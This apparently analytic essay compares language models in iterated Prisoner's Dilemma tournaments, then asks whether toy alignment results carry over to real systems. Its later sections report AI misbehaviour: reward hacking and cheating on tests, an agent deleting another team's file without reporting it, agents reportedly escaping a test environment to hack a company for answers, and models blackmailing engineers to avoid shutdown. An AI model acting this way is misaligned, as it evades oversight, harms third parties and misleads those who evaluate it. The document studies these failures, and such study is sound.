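The separation between fields ranks third among the explanations. It explains why alignment papers do not cite Danielson better than it explains why developers did not use his methods. Better evidence about funding and careers could raise its rank.

Fragility and distrust of evolution are the least important reasons, and their order is uncertain. Fragility was a sound reason to be careful with the simulations, but hardly anyone in AI cited it. Several safety writers did cite distrust of evolution, but developers adopted another method that some of the same writers had called unsafe. Fragility seems slightly more important, because dependable rules for cooperation might have attracted engineers whatever they thought of evolution.

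## What do language models do when they play the same games?

Most language models cooperate with an opponent that cooperates and defect against one that defects, roughly as tit for tat does, though a few defect almost regardless of what the opponent does. Since 2025, researchers have revived Axelrod's design with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and have found large differences between them. But these differences vary with the model version and the wording of the instructions, and there is little evidence yet that they predict how a model behaves on real tasks.

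Entrants in Axelrod's tournaments submitted strategies as code, which anyone could read. To have a language model play, researchers usually describe the payoffs in words, list the moves so far and ask the model for its next move. They have to infer its strategy from the moves it makes.

### Seven tournaments

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) describes seven evolutionary tournaments that used Axelrod's payoffs. Six of them started with 24 players: two copies each of an OpenAI model, a Google Gemini model and ten fixed strategies. The fixed strategies included tit for tat, grim trigger, win-stay/lose-shift and a program that moved at random. Another, called Bayesian, estimated which of four simple strategies it was facing and played the best reply.

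Each tournament had five phases. In each phase, every player met every other, and copies of high-scoring strategies then replaced copies of low-scoring ones. Before each move, a model received the payoffs, the history of the match and the chance that the match would end after that round. The models had to give a written reason for each move, and they produced nearly 32,000 in all.

The chance that the game would end after each round was 10, 25 or 75 percent, so the continuation probability, w, was 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. Cooperating is the best response to tit for tat only when w is at least 2/3, so a good player should cooperate with reciprocators in the first two settings and defect in the third.

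The older models in the table are GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the newer ones are GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model started with two copies, except in the last tournament, where it started with four.

| Tournament and chance of ending | Gemini cooperated | OpenAI cooperated | Gemini copies at end | OpenAI copies at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, 10% | 63% | 81% | 2 | 2 |
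| Older models, 25% | 47% | 80% | 2 | 2 |
| Newer models, 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| Newer models, 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| Newer models, 75% | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |
| Newer models, 10%, random player re-added each phase | 84% | 87% | 3 | 2 |
| Three companies' models, 10% | 93% | 96% | 6 | 3 |

When matches were likely to end at once, Gemini almost completely stopped cooperating, while OpenAI's model cooperated more than in most of the other tournaments and died out after two phases. One of its written reasons included the 75 percent chance of the match ending, but it still cooperated, with the stated aim of building trust for later rounds. The final population consisted of Gemini and a version of tit for tat that opens by defecting, so nearly every player earned 1 point a round.

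Over that whole tournament, Gemini averaged 2.21 points a round and OpenAI's model averaged 2.17. The scores were probably this close because OpenAI's model played only in the early phases, when some cooperators remained, while Gemini went on to play mostly against other defectors.

Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku joined for the last tournament and was the most forgiving of the three models. After an opponent exploited it, Claude cooperated in the next round 63 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for OpenAI's model and 9 percent for Gemini. Claude finished with five copies, and OpenAI's model finished with three.

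Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the models are highly competitive and that each company's models have a distinctive "fingerprint". The evidence for competitiveness is weak, because it was easy to survive. The computer rounded the number of copies, so a strategy with two copies gained another only if it scored at least about 12 percent above the average, and lost one only if it scored at least about 13 percent below. In the tournament with the newer models and a 25 percent chance of ending, no strategy scored far enough from the average to gain or lose a copy, and even the random player kept both of its copies. Payne and Alloui-Cros treat this setting as especially stable, but rounding may explain the result just as well.

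Each tournament also ran only once, and reruns of Axelrod's second tournament showed that the winner can easily change from one run to the next. The cooperation rates are more reliable because they are based on many moves.

Two further language models classified a tenth of the written reasons and found that about 94 percent of Gemini's and 76 percent of those from OpenAI's models mentioned how long the match might last. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that this reasoning drives the moves. In the 25 percent setting, Gemini cooperated 63 percent of the time when its reason mentioned the match's length and 82 percent when it did not. That fits their claim, but a model might also mention the length because it is about to defect. A stronger test would alter the reason and see whether the move changed.

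### A tournament with 240 strategies

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) tested models against 240 classic strategies. Matches either lasted 50 rounds, a length both players knew, or had a 5 percent chance of ending after each round. The researchers repeated each pairing 20 times. They report that the models matched or beat the best classic strategies. They also found the models nice, provocable and generous, the traits that helped programs in Axelrod's tournaments.

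Part of their case is that the models had more wins than their opponents. Wins are a poor measure in this game, as the results for extortionate strategies showed.

Singh and colleagues also compared a model with ten people whose opponent changed strategy partway through a match. Their table shows that the model adjusted in 3.7 rounds and the people in 5.4, yet they write in their introduction that models adapt more slowly than people. They also report that, against opponents with a fixed strategy, the model cooperated on 81 percent of its moves and earned 4.25. If that means points per round, it is impossible, because a player who cooperates that often can average at most about 3.4, even against someone who always cooperates. Given these problems, and because the main text does not name the models, this tournament adds little to the evidence from the others.

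### Twenty-five models

An earlier study by Elif Akata and colleagues (2025) suggested that models might be less forgiving than OpenAI's model was in the evolutionary tournaments. In it, GPT-4 kept defecting after its opponent defected once. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) cites this study, among others, as evidence that trust is hard to restore in models, as it is in people.

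Akata and colleagues also used Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. The fair solution is to take turns. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of fifteen comparisons between models and people, lists this as a game in which the models did worse than people. Overall, the review finds models "more fair, cooperative, or Nash-converging" than people, where "Nash-converging" means closer to equilibrium play. This pattern is rather loose, because cooperation and equilibrium play are opposites in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma.

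In the largest comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games and collected about 827,000 decisions. The moves had neutral labels, such as J and F. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt told the models this. The models behaved similarly in games of coordination and competition, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games, some almost never cooperated while others did so more than two thirds of the time.

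| | Cooperated overall | After the other cooperated | After the other defected | In the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72% | 93% | 5% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 78% | 3% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 2% | 1% | under 3% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth, when retaliation was no longer possible. Claude still cooperated in most of its final rounds. Affonso suggests that Claude's training may have made cooperation something like an end in itself, but acknowledges that the model may not reason backward from the last round in these games.

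Affonso also separates strict reciprocators, such as Claude, from "grudge-holders", such as Gemini 3 Pro, and compares the two types to tit for tat and grim trigger. The table's figures cannot support that distinction. Both strategies always defect right after the other player defects. They differ only when an opponent that has defected resumes cooperating, and the table does not measure that case separately.

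The overall rates also depend on which opponents each model played. Claude Opus 4.6 and eight other leading models played only fixed strategies, once for each combination of game and opponent. GPT-5 Nano and fifteen others also played one another. A reciprocating model cooperates more when its opponents do, so part of the gap between the leading models and the rest may come from this difference in opponents. The difference can't explain GPT-5 Nano's behavior, because that model defected even after the other player cooperated.

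A company's models do not seem to keep the same style of play from one generation to the next. The cooperation rate of Google's Flash models rose from 8 percent for Gemini 2.0 to 57 percent for Gemini 3. The rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 6 percent for GPT-5 Mini, though the larger GPT-5.4 was back at 48 percent. In the 2025 tournaments, OpenAI's models were trusting and Google's were ruthless, but predictions based on those results would have been wrong about several of their successors.

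### Asking models for whole strategies

A model can also write a complete strategy, as Axelrod's entrants did. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four models to write 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three kinds of instruction. A model from the same company as the one that wrote the strategy then turned it into code. Strategies from each set played one another in matches of 1,000 rounds.

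Zúñiga Bolívar used their scores in an evolutionary simulation with twelve agents, each of which drew its strategies from one of the three attitudes. At each step the computer copied one agent, favouring high scorers, and removed another, until all twelve had the same attitude. The simulation ran 500 times for each condition.

When runs began with four agents of each kind and the prompt asked directly for strategies, aggressive agents took over in only 2 percent of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, and in 14 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chance alone would give 33 percent. The models wrote aggressive strategies because the instructions asked for them, so the result shows how well those strategies scored, not which kind a model would choose. Zúñiga Bolívar calls the result a cooperative bias in the models, but strategies that cooperate with each other had already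 done well in long games before language models played them.

When each move had a 10 percent chance of going wrong, the aggressive attitude took over more often for every model and every kind of instruction. This fits the older finding that noise damages reciprocity.

### Training a model on the game

The tournaments test models that are already trained. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) instead used the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma to fine-tune a small version of Google's Gemma 2, with about two billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. They wrote moral principles into the reward, as they had proposed for simpler learning programs, rather than asking people to rate the model's answers.

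One reward followed deontological ethics, which judges actions by rules, and penalised the model for defecting against a player who had just cooperated. Another, utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' points. Tennant and colleagues showed that training with moral rewards could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy.

They then tested the trained models on four other matrix games: Stag Hunt, Chicken, Bach or Stravinsky (another name for Battle of the Sexes) and Defective Coordination. Some moral strategies carried over to several of these games, but not completely.

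Success in a new game does not always show which principle a model has learned. In Stag Hunt, two hunters do best if both go after the stag, so a model makes the same move whether it has learned to cooperate or to raise the players' total payoff. Defective Coordination is more informative, because both players do best if both choose the move that would count as defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A model that has learned to raise the total should switch to that move, while one that has only learned to cooperate will do badly by the utilitarian standard.

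In all these games the model only chose between two moves. Tennant and colleagues did not have it negotiate a contract or share a budget with other agents, and it was far smaller than the models companies use for such work. Their experiment shows that a moral reward can change how a model plays games other than the one it was trained on, but not that it changes how the model acts outside games.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) applies a more direct method to the much larger GPT-4o. The researchers calculated the best moves for a selfish agent and for a morally motivated one in a Prisoner's Dilemma where one player moves first, then trained the model on those moves as correct answers. This avoids trial and error, but it requires calculating the right answer beforehand, which is rarely possible outside matrix games.

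Moral training may also make models easier to exploit. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites earlier findings that ethical constraints can encourage cooperation but leave models more vulnerable to selfish agents. The utilitarian reward has this weakness, but the deontological reward at least permits retaliation, because it penalises defection only against someone who has just cooperated.

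### Axelrod in the training data

Language models learn from text that includes decades of writing about the iterated prisoner's dilemma and how to play it. This gives them the same kind of advantage that entrants to Axelrod's second tournament got from studying the first, but a much larger one.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memory cannot explain their results, because their matches ended at random, some opponents moved unpredictably, and nobody had published matches between these models. This makes it unlikely that a model was copying a match it had seen, but it could still have learned the usual advice from the literature, which is to reciprocate when a game will probably continue and defect when it will probably stop. Some of the models' written reasons also use a term from that literature, identifying an opponent as tit for tat.

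Renaming the moves helps only partly. Affonso replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with letters but, in the standard version, kept the familiar payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the moves blue and yellow and lowers the highest payoff to 4, but its prompt also tells the model that it is a human with limited ability to work out the best strategy. If the model then plays like a person, it is unclear how much of the resemblance comes from that instruction.

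Where the behaviour came from matters little to a company that wants to know how a model will play this game, but it matters a good deal for claims about the model's reasoning or values. A model may know the right answer to a famous puzzle and still act differently in a dispute over a late delivery that has the same payoffs.

### Changing the words

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) cites studies in which changing the story around a game dramatically changed a model's strategy, although the payoffs were identical. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) cites work with a testing framework called FAIRGAME, which found that wording can affect play as strongly as the choice of model does.

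Even the size of the payoffs may affect how a model plays. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) tests whether models cooperate more or less when every payoff is multiplied by the same factor. In theory this changes nothing, because every threshold for w is a ratio of differences between payoffs. A model that played differently would be responding to something other than the structure of the game.

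Zúñiga Bolívar's results allow a direct comparison between the effects of wording and company. The models wrote strategies in response to a direct request and to one that disguised the game as a real situation, such as a trade negotiation. In a third version, they criticised and rewrote their strategies from the direct request. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over when eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive and there was no noise.

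| | Direct request | Disguised game | Strategies revised by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 32% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 65% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 60% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22% | 46% | 28% |

Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the outcome correlates most strongly with the company behind the model. In this condition, though, the instructions matter at least as much. Averaged over the four models, aggressive takeovers rise from about 24 percent with the direct request to about 51 percent with either of the other two. The averages for the four models differ less, ranging from 32 to 53 percent. Disguising the game also made takeovers more common for all four models, which suggests that play in the textbook version may not predict behaviour in a real negotiation.

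Most of the other studies leave this problem open. Singh and colleagues tried several prompts and kept the one that gave the most consistent results, so their numbers are steadier but don't show how much the wording matters. Affonso planned tests with cover stories and different stated goals but did not run them at scale. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) is mainly about this sensitivity, and its design has 30 runs per condition, which helps distinguish effects of the prompt from chance.

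### From games to work

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) directly tested whether play in games predicts teamwork. In the study, 41 open-weight models played six games about joint effort and shared resources, none of which was the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The researchers then put copies of each model in four teams. The teams analysed artificial scientific datasets with known answers, passed their results along and wrote a report, while paying for their computing from one shared budget. Another language model graded each report from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness. The researchers did 17,388 runs and controlled for the models' size and their scores on tests of general ability.

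The table shows how the grades differed, on average, for models that did one standard deviation more of something in a game.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, when the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | +0.02 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| Contributions to the player's own group | −0.05 | +0.15 | −0.27 |
| Withdrawals from a pool that funds joint production | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.23 |

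Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative profiles robustly predict results. Behaviour in the games was correlated with differences in the reports, but more cooperative models did not consistently write better reports. Models that made more effort wrote reports that were slightly more accurate but less complete. Models that gave more to their group wrote reports that were less accurate and much less complete, but better in quality.

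Withdrawals have the most consistent relation to the grades. Kumar and colleagues treat heavy withdrawal as a failure to conserve shared resources, but players in that game must withdraw something to do good work, and one worthless contribution ruins a group's output. Under their formula, if ten players in two groups of five all withdraw the same whole number of units, each must take at least 6 of the 10 allowed for production to succeed. Very low withdrawals may therefore reflect failure at the game rather than restraint.

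Two other measures are even harder to interpret. Taking more from a common pool was associated with a quality grade 0.65 higher when players could not punish each other, but 0.52 lower when they could. Both effects are very large for a scale from 0 to 1. The two measures probably overlap so much that the statistical analysis could not separate them properly.

In one part of the study, prompting models to think about what the other players believed and wanted made them play the games more cooperatively. The same kind of prompt made the teams' reports slightly more complete, by about 0.02, but had no clear effect on their accuracy or quality.

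## How well do alignment results from toy environments carry over to real systems?

Toy environments have been good for finding failures that later turned up in language models, and fairly good for explaining them. They have been less reliable for identifying the best remedy, and almost useless for predicting how often a failure will occur.

### Four kinds of claim

Researchers can use a toy result to argue that something can happen, explain why it happens, judge which method is best, or estimate how often something happens. The simulations of cooperation produced examples of each.

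| Claim | Example | What happened when researchers changed the setup |
|---|---|---|
| It can happen | Egoists can come to cooperate | It happened again in many other models |
| Why it happens | Copies of tit for tat do badly with noise because they keep retaliating | The same thing happened in the reruns |
| Which method is best | Tit for tat scores highest | Other strategies won against other opponents |
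| How often it happens | 62 percent of random populations end up dividing the cake equally | Nearly all did when players bargained with neighbours |

Showing that a behavior is possible takes only one example, which a toy environment can provide. An explanation of the behavior carries over if the same cause is at work in the larger system. A ranking of methods also depends on the task and on which methods are compared, and how often a behavior occurs depends on nearly every detail of the setup.

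### Reward hacking

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind, introduced a set of small puzzles for testing whether learning programs behave safely. In some of the puzzles, the program learns from an observed score, while a hidden score measures what the designers wanted. In Boat Race, the designers want the program to complete laps, but it earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, so it can also collect points by stepping on and off the same tile. In Tomato Watering, it can use a bucket to make all the tomatoes look watered.

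Leike and colleagues tested two learning programs of the time on the puzzles, and neither solved them satisfactorily. Nine years later, in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave text versions of the puzzles to four language models.

| Puzzle | Model | Observed score | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato Watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Boat Race | GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
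| Boat Race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Safe Interruptibility | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.6 | 41.3 |

In one Boat Race episode, GPT-5-mini kept moving back and forth between two squares, even after writing in its reasoning that it had been doing so. The Qwen model completed laps.

Safe Interruptibility tests whether a model will let a special tile shut it down. Qwen got a high hidden score by accident, because it misidentified the tile as an object to collect and walked into it. After the shutdown, it inferred that it must have picked the object up.

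Some of the apparent cheating may also be confusion, because the prompts left out the goal and the scoring rules. When Çağatan and Zhao told another Qwen model to complete laps, its hidden score in Boat Race rose from −9 to 22.

The training experiments are easier to interpret. Smaller Qwen models scored badly on both measures at first, but after reinforcement learning on the observed score, a gap opened between the two scores. In Boat Race, models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters learned to step back and forth, which earned them about 22 observed points and almost no hidden ones. Neither prompts that encouraged exploration nor a longer memory of past moves prevented the same kind of failure in another puzzle.

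Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a failure to explore, in which the models immediately find a rewarding behaviour and settle into it before trying anything better. That is plausible for some of the puzzles, but less so for Boat Race. The model that completed laps had an observed score of 24, compared with 22 for stepping back and forth, so even a model that had discovered laps would have gained little by switching to them. The older explanation, that the reward does not separate good behaviour from bad, seems sufficient.

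Language models do cheat on more realistic tasks. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a 25-scenario test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

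The table gives the rates for some of the 20 models. The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *OpenAI and Anthropic agents cheat far less than their competitors* (2026, in Ukrainian).

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
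| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Nobody could have predicted these rates from a gridworld. They differ by a factor of almost eight among Google's models alone.

Measured rates of cheating also depend on what researchers count. For *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Michael Kouremetis had 22 models attempt 23 cybersecurity tasks. With the ordinary prompt, models passed 41.5 percent of the time but passed honestly only 26.1 percent of the time. They therefore passed by cheating in about 15 percent of all runs, which is 37 percent of the runs they passed. Earlier audits had reported cheating in 0.3 percent of logs and 3.4 percent of successful runs.

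An audit also finds only the cheating its tools can detect. For this reason, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats its figures as lower bounds. NIST, the American standards agency, warns that its figures show what its current tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

In Kouremetis's study, the strictest prompt cut the models' rate of cheating from 33 percent to 8.5 percent. However, four models cheated more, and cheating shifted from looking up solutions online to probing the system that ran the test. A developer who measured only the lookups would have overestimated the improvement.

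Cheating on tests can also do damage outside them. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about more important ones. An August 2026 Anthropic study, mentioned by InternetUA, gives this some support, since models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. But a model that cheats twice as often on Gray Swan's test isn't necessarily twice as dangerous elsewhere.

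### Learning the wrong goal

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Langosco and colleagues, showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent avoids enemies to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which during training was always next to the wall at the right-hand end of the level.

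When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin away from the end of the level, the agent often missed it and ran to the end anyway. It could still play well, but it had learned to run right rather than to collect the coin. Its training score could not have shown this, because in training both goals led to the same place.

The more often the coin appeared in random places during training, the less often the agent missed it in the tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, repeated the experiment and found that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to learn to find it anywhere in the level.

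A language model could have the same problem if a grader scores its answers. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves just like one that pursues the task, as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour.

Langosco and colleagues could separate the two goals by moving the coin. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the OpenAI blog version of the same study, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead changed what the model believed about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that had no safety training, and used invented documents to train each version to believe that its grader preferred one kind of behaviour while users or developers preferred another. Then they measured whose preference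 each version followed. Versions from later in the run followed the grader's preference more often.

Højmark and colleagues cite the CoinRun agent as a precedent, so this toy result did reach research on a large model. It gave researchers a possible failure to look for and a way to test for it, which was to separate two goals that had always coincided in training. The explanation for the failure carried over only in part, because the CoinRun agent just had to learn to run right, whereas a model that seeks approval has to represent the grader and work out what the grader wants.

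It is unclear how common the problem is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 were trained differently, so this doesn't refute the finding about o3, but it counts against assuming that reinforcement learning always has this effect.

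### Does varied training help?

Results from CoinRun suggest that developers should train their models on more varied tasks. But Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. The prediction comes from a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning.

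A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose training has 20 rounds, and a habit's weight doubles each round it earns a reward. For each kind of task, the model has a habit that works only on that kind and starts with a weight of 100. It also has one general habit, working out what the grader wants, which works on every task but starts with a weight of 1.

| Kinds of task | Rounds for each | Final weight of each special habit | Final weight of the general habit |
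|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 105 million | 1 million |
| 2 | 10 | 102,400 | 1 million |
| 5 | 4 | 1,600 | 1 million |
| 20 | 1 | 200 | 1 million |

With one kind of task, the special habit keeps its hundredfold lead. With twenty, training strengthens each special habit only once but the general habit in every round. The example assumes that both habits earn equal rewards and that the general habit carries over fully between tasks, which might not happen in a real model.

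*Physics of RL*, a forum post that also uses a toy model, makes a similar prediction. In that model, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at first, if the training is varied enough.

This is consistent with the CoinRun result. Moving the coin helps because the coin is then no longer always at the wall. Adding new tasks doesn't separate doing a task well from getting a high score in the same way, because every task has a grader. Developers could add cases in which the grader's scores differ from what people want, and reward the model for doing what people want. But anyone who could do that reliably would already have a better grader. So the explanation from CoinRun still applies to language models, but adding new tasks, the obvious remedy, might make the problem worse.

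Reinforcement learning of this kind has much in common with the replicator equation. Suppose that a model uses strategy i with probability pᵢ. After each small step of training, the computer multiplies that probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the strategy's reward, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one. If rᵢ is the strategy's average reward and A is the model's average reward over all its strategies, then

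dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − A)

This is the replicator equation, with probabilities in place of shares of a population. Grouping the strategies by whether they have a certain trait gives

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(r₁ − r₀)

where x is the probability that the model shows the trait, r₁ is its average reward when it does, and r₀ is its average reward when it does not. The trait spreads whenever r₁ is higher than r₀, even if it does nothing to earn the reward and merely tends to accompany something that does. Biologists know the same effect in genes, which can become common because they sit near a useful one.

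In 1997 the economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin showed that a simple kind of reinforcement learning approximates the replicator equation. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi call the equation a traditional tool for studying programs that learn together, but note that it leaves out the random effects that make training runs differ.

Çağatan and Zhao's training method also resembles the equation, because it compares each attempt with the average of a group of attempts. Training cannot strengthen a strategy that the model never tries, just as a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero in the equation. Çağatan and Zhao say this is why their models never learned the safe path in one of the puzzles. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a related "rich-get-richer" effect, which makes a model's habits before training especially important.

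Training a real model resembles evolution in general more than it resembles evolutionary game theory. In Axelrod's simulations, a strategy's score depended on which other strategies were common. When a grader scores a model's answers, an answer's score does not depend on how common the model's other possible answers are. A real model's strategies also share internal connections, so training that strengthens one may strengthen others that were never rewarded.

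### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise machines that know more than they do. Two AIs argue for different answers, and a person decides which is more convincing. Irving and colleagues hoped that defending a lie would be harder than refuting one.

"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could see only a few pixels of each picture. Two debaters could see the whole picture and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The judge named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time with six random pixels, and 88.9 percent of the time with six pixels from a debate. With four pixels, its accuracy rose from 48.2 to 85.2 percent.

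This task was unusually favourable to debate because there were only a few moves to follow, and a debater could choose a misleading pixel but not invent one. People arguing in words can make things up. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people answer hard questions about a text, with or without arguments that other people had written for the competing answers, and found that the arguments did not help.

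Debate between language models did better in 2024, when Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models argue about a story that the judge could not read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Judges' accuracy rose from 48 percent without debate to 76 percent with it when the judges were models, and from 60 to 88 percent when they were people.

In those conditions, much as in the digit experiment, the debaters knew something that the judge did not, and the judge could trust part of the evidence. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks in the same year. Debate consistently beat an arrangement in which a single AI argued for an answer that might be wrong. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when only the debaters could read the text. On tasks where the judge had the same information as the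 debaters, the results were mixed.

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater can build an argument with so many steps that the honest debater knows it is wrong somewhere but cannot find the mistake. The judge then has no good way to tell it from a sound argument, a problem that could hardly have arisen with six pixels.

The digit experiment was therefore right that debate can help a weaker judge. But whether debate is the best method depends on the task.

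### Narrow and broad training

Tennant and colleagues' small language model kept some of its moral strategies from the Prisoner's Dilemma when it played other matrix games. Anthropic has studied a similar question with much larger models. In 2025 its researchers put models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's summary of its later work on the problem, reports that Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96 percent of the time.

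*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to prevent this in older Claude models. Training a model on cases very like the test improved its score on the test but not its results in separate audits. Training it to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas worked better, although the model faced no dilemma itself.

Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training on good answers reduced blackmail from 22 to 15 percent, but adding the ethical reasoning behind the same answers reduced it to 3 percent. Training on 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of material that resembled the test.

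If a system was trained on material close to the test, a high score is weak evidence that its alignment will carry over to real use. The machine-learned strategies' wins over tit for tat are weak evidence too, because those strategies were trained against opponents similar to the ones they were tested on.

The same training can also have different effects on different models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents that discussed how the models were supposed to behave. Two models that then received identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. A developer who copies another company's method may therefore not get the same result.

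Some remedies carry over. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The agents could test their ideas repeatedly on public benchmarks, so they could easily have found methods that worked only there. But the best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

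These new settings were still tests, and fairly similar to the original ones. Results from actual use are less encouraging. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, but Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

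Kutasov and colleagues' results are compatible with this. They found that some kinds of training carry over much better than others, but they did not show that any kind carries over everywhere. Broad training that includes reasons now seems more promising than training on the test, but a perfect score on one fictional dilemma is still weak evidence of how a model will handle another.

Models in 2026 also often suspect that they are being tested. The Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter's *Stated values revealed habits* gives this as one reason why simple dilemmas don't predict behaviour in real use. Axelrod's fixed strategies didn't have this problem because they had no way to detect whether they were in a tournament.

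### Results that did not carry over

Penalties for side effects worked well in gridworlds but seem to have had little influence on how developers train language models. In one gridworld, a box blocks the agent's path to its goal. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports an observed score of 45 and a hidden score of 35 if the agent pushes the box straight ahead into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, and 43 for both scores if the agent makes a short detour and pushes the box sideways. Any penalty of more than 2 points for trapping the box makes the detour the better choice.

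The hard part is to define a penalty that doesn't mention boxes. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed penalising an agent for making situations harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. The following year, Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed choosing a set of other goals and penalising any change in how well the agent could achieve them. For an action a in situation s, the penalty is proportional to

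Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

Qᵢ is how much of goal i the agent could expect to achieve after acting or doing nothing, and the sum covers all the chosen goals. Trapping the box changes many of these values, so the agent gets a large penalty for it even if nobody has told it that boxes matter. In 2020 Turner and colleagues made the method work in a larger and more complicated game.

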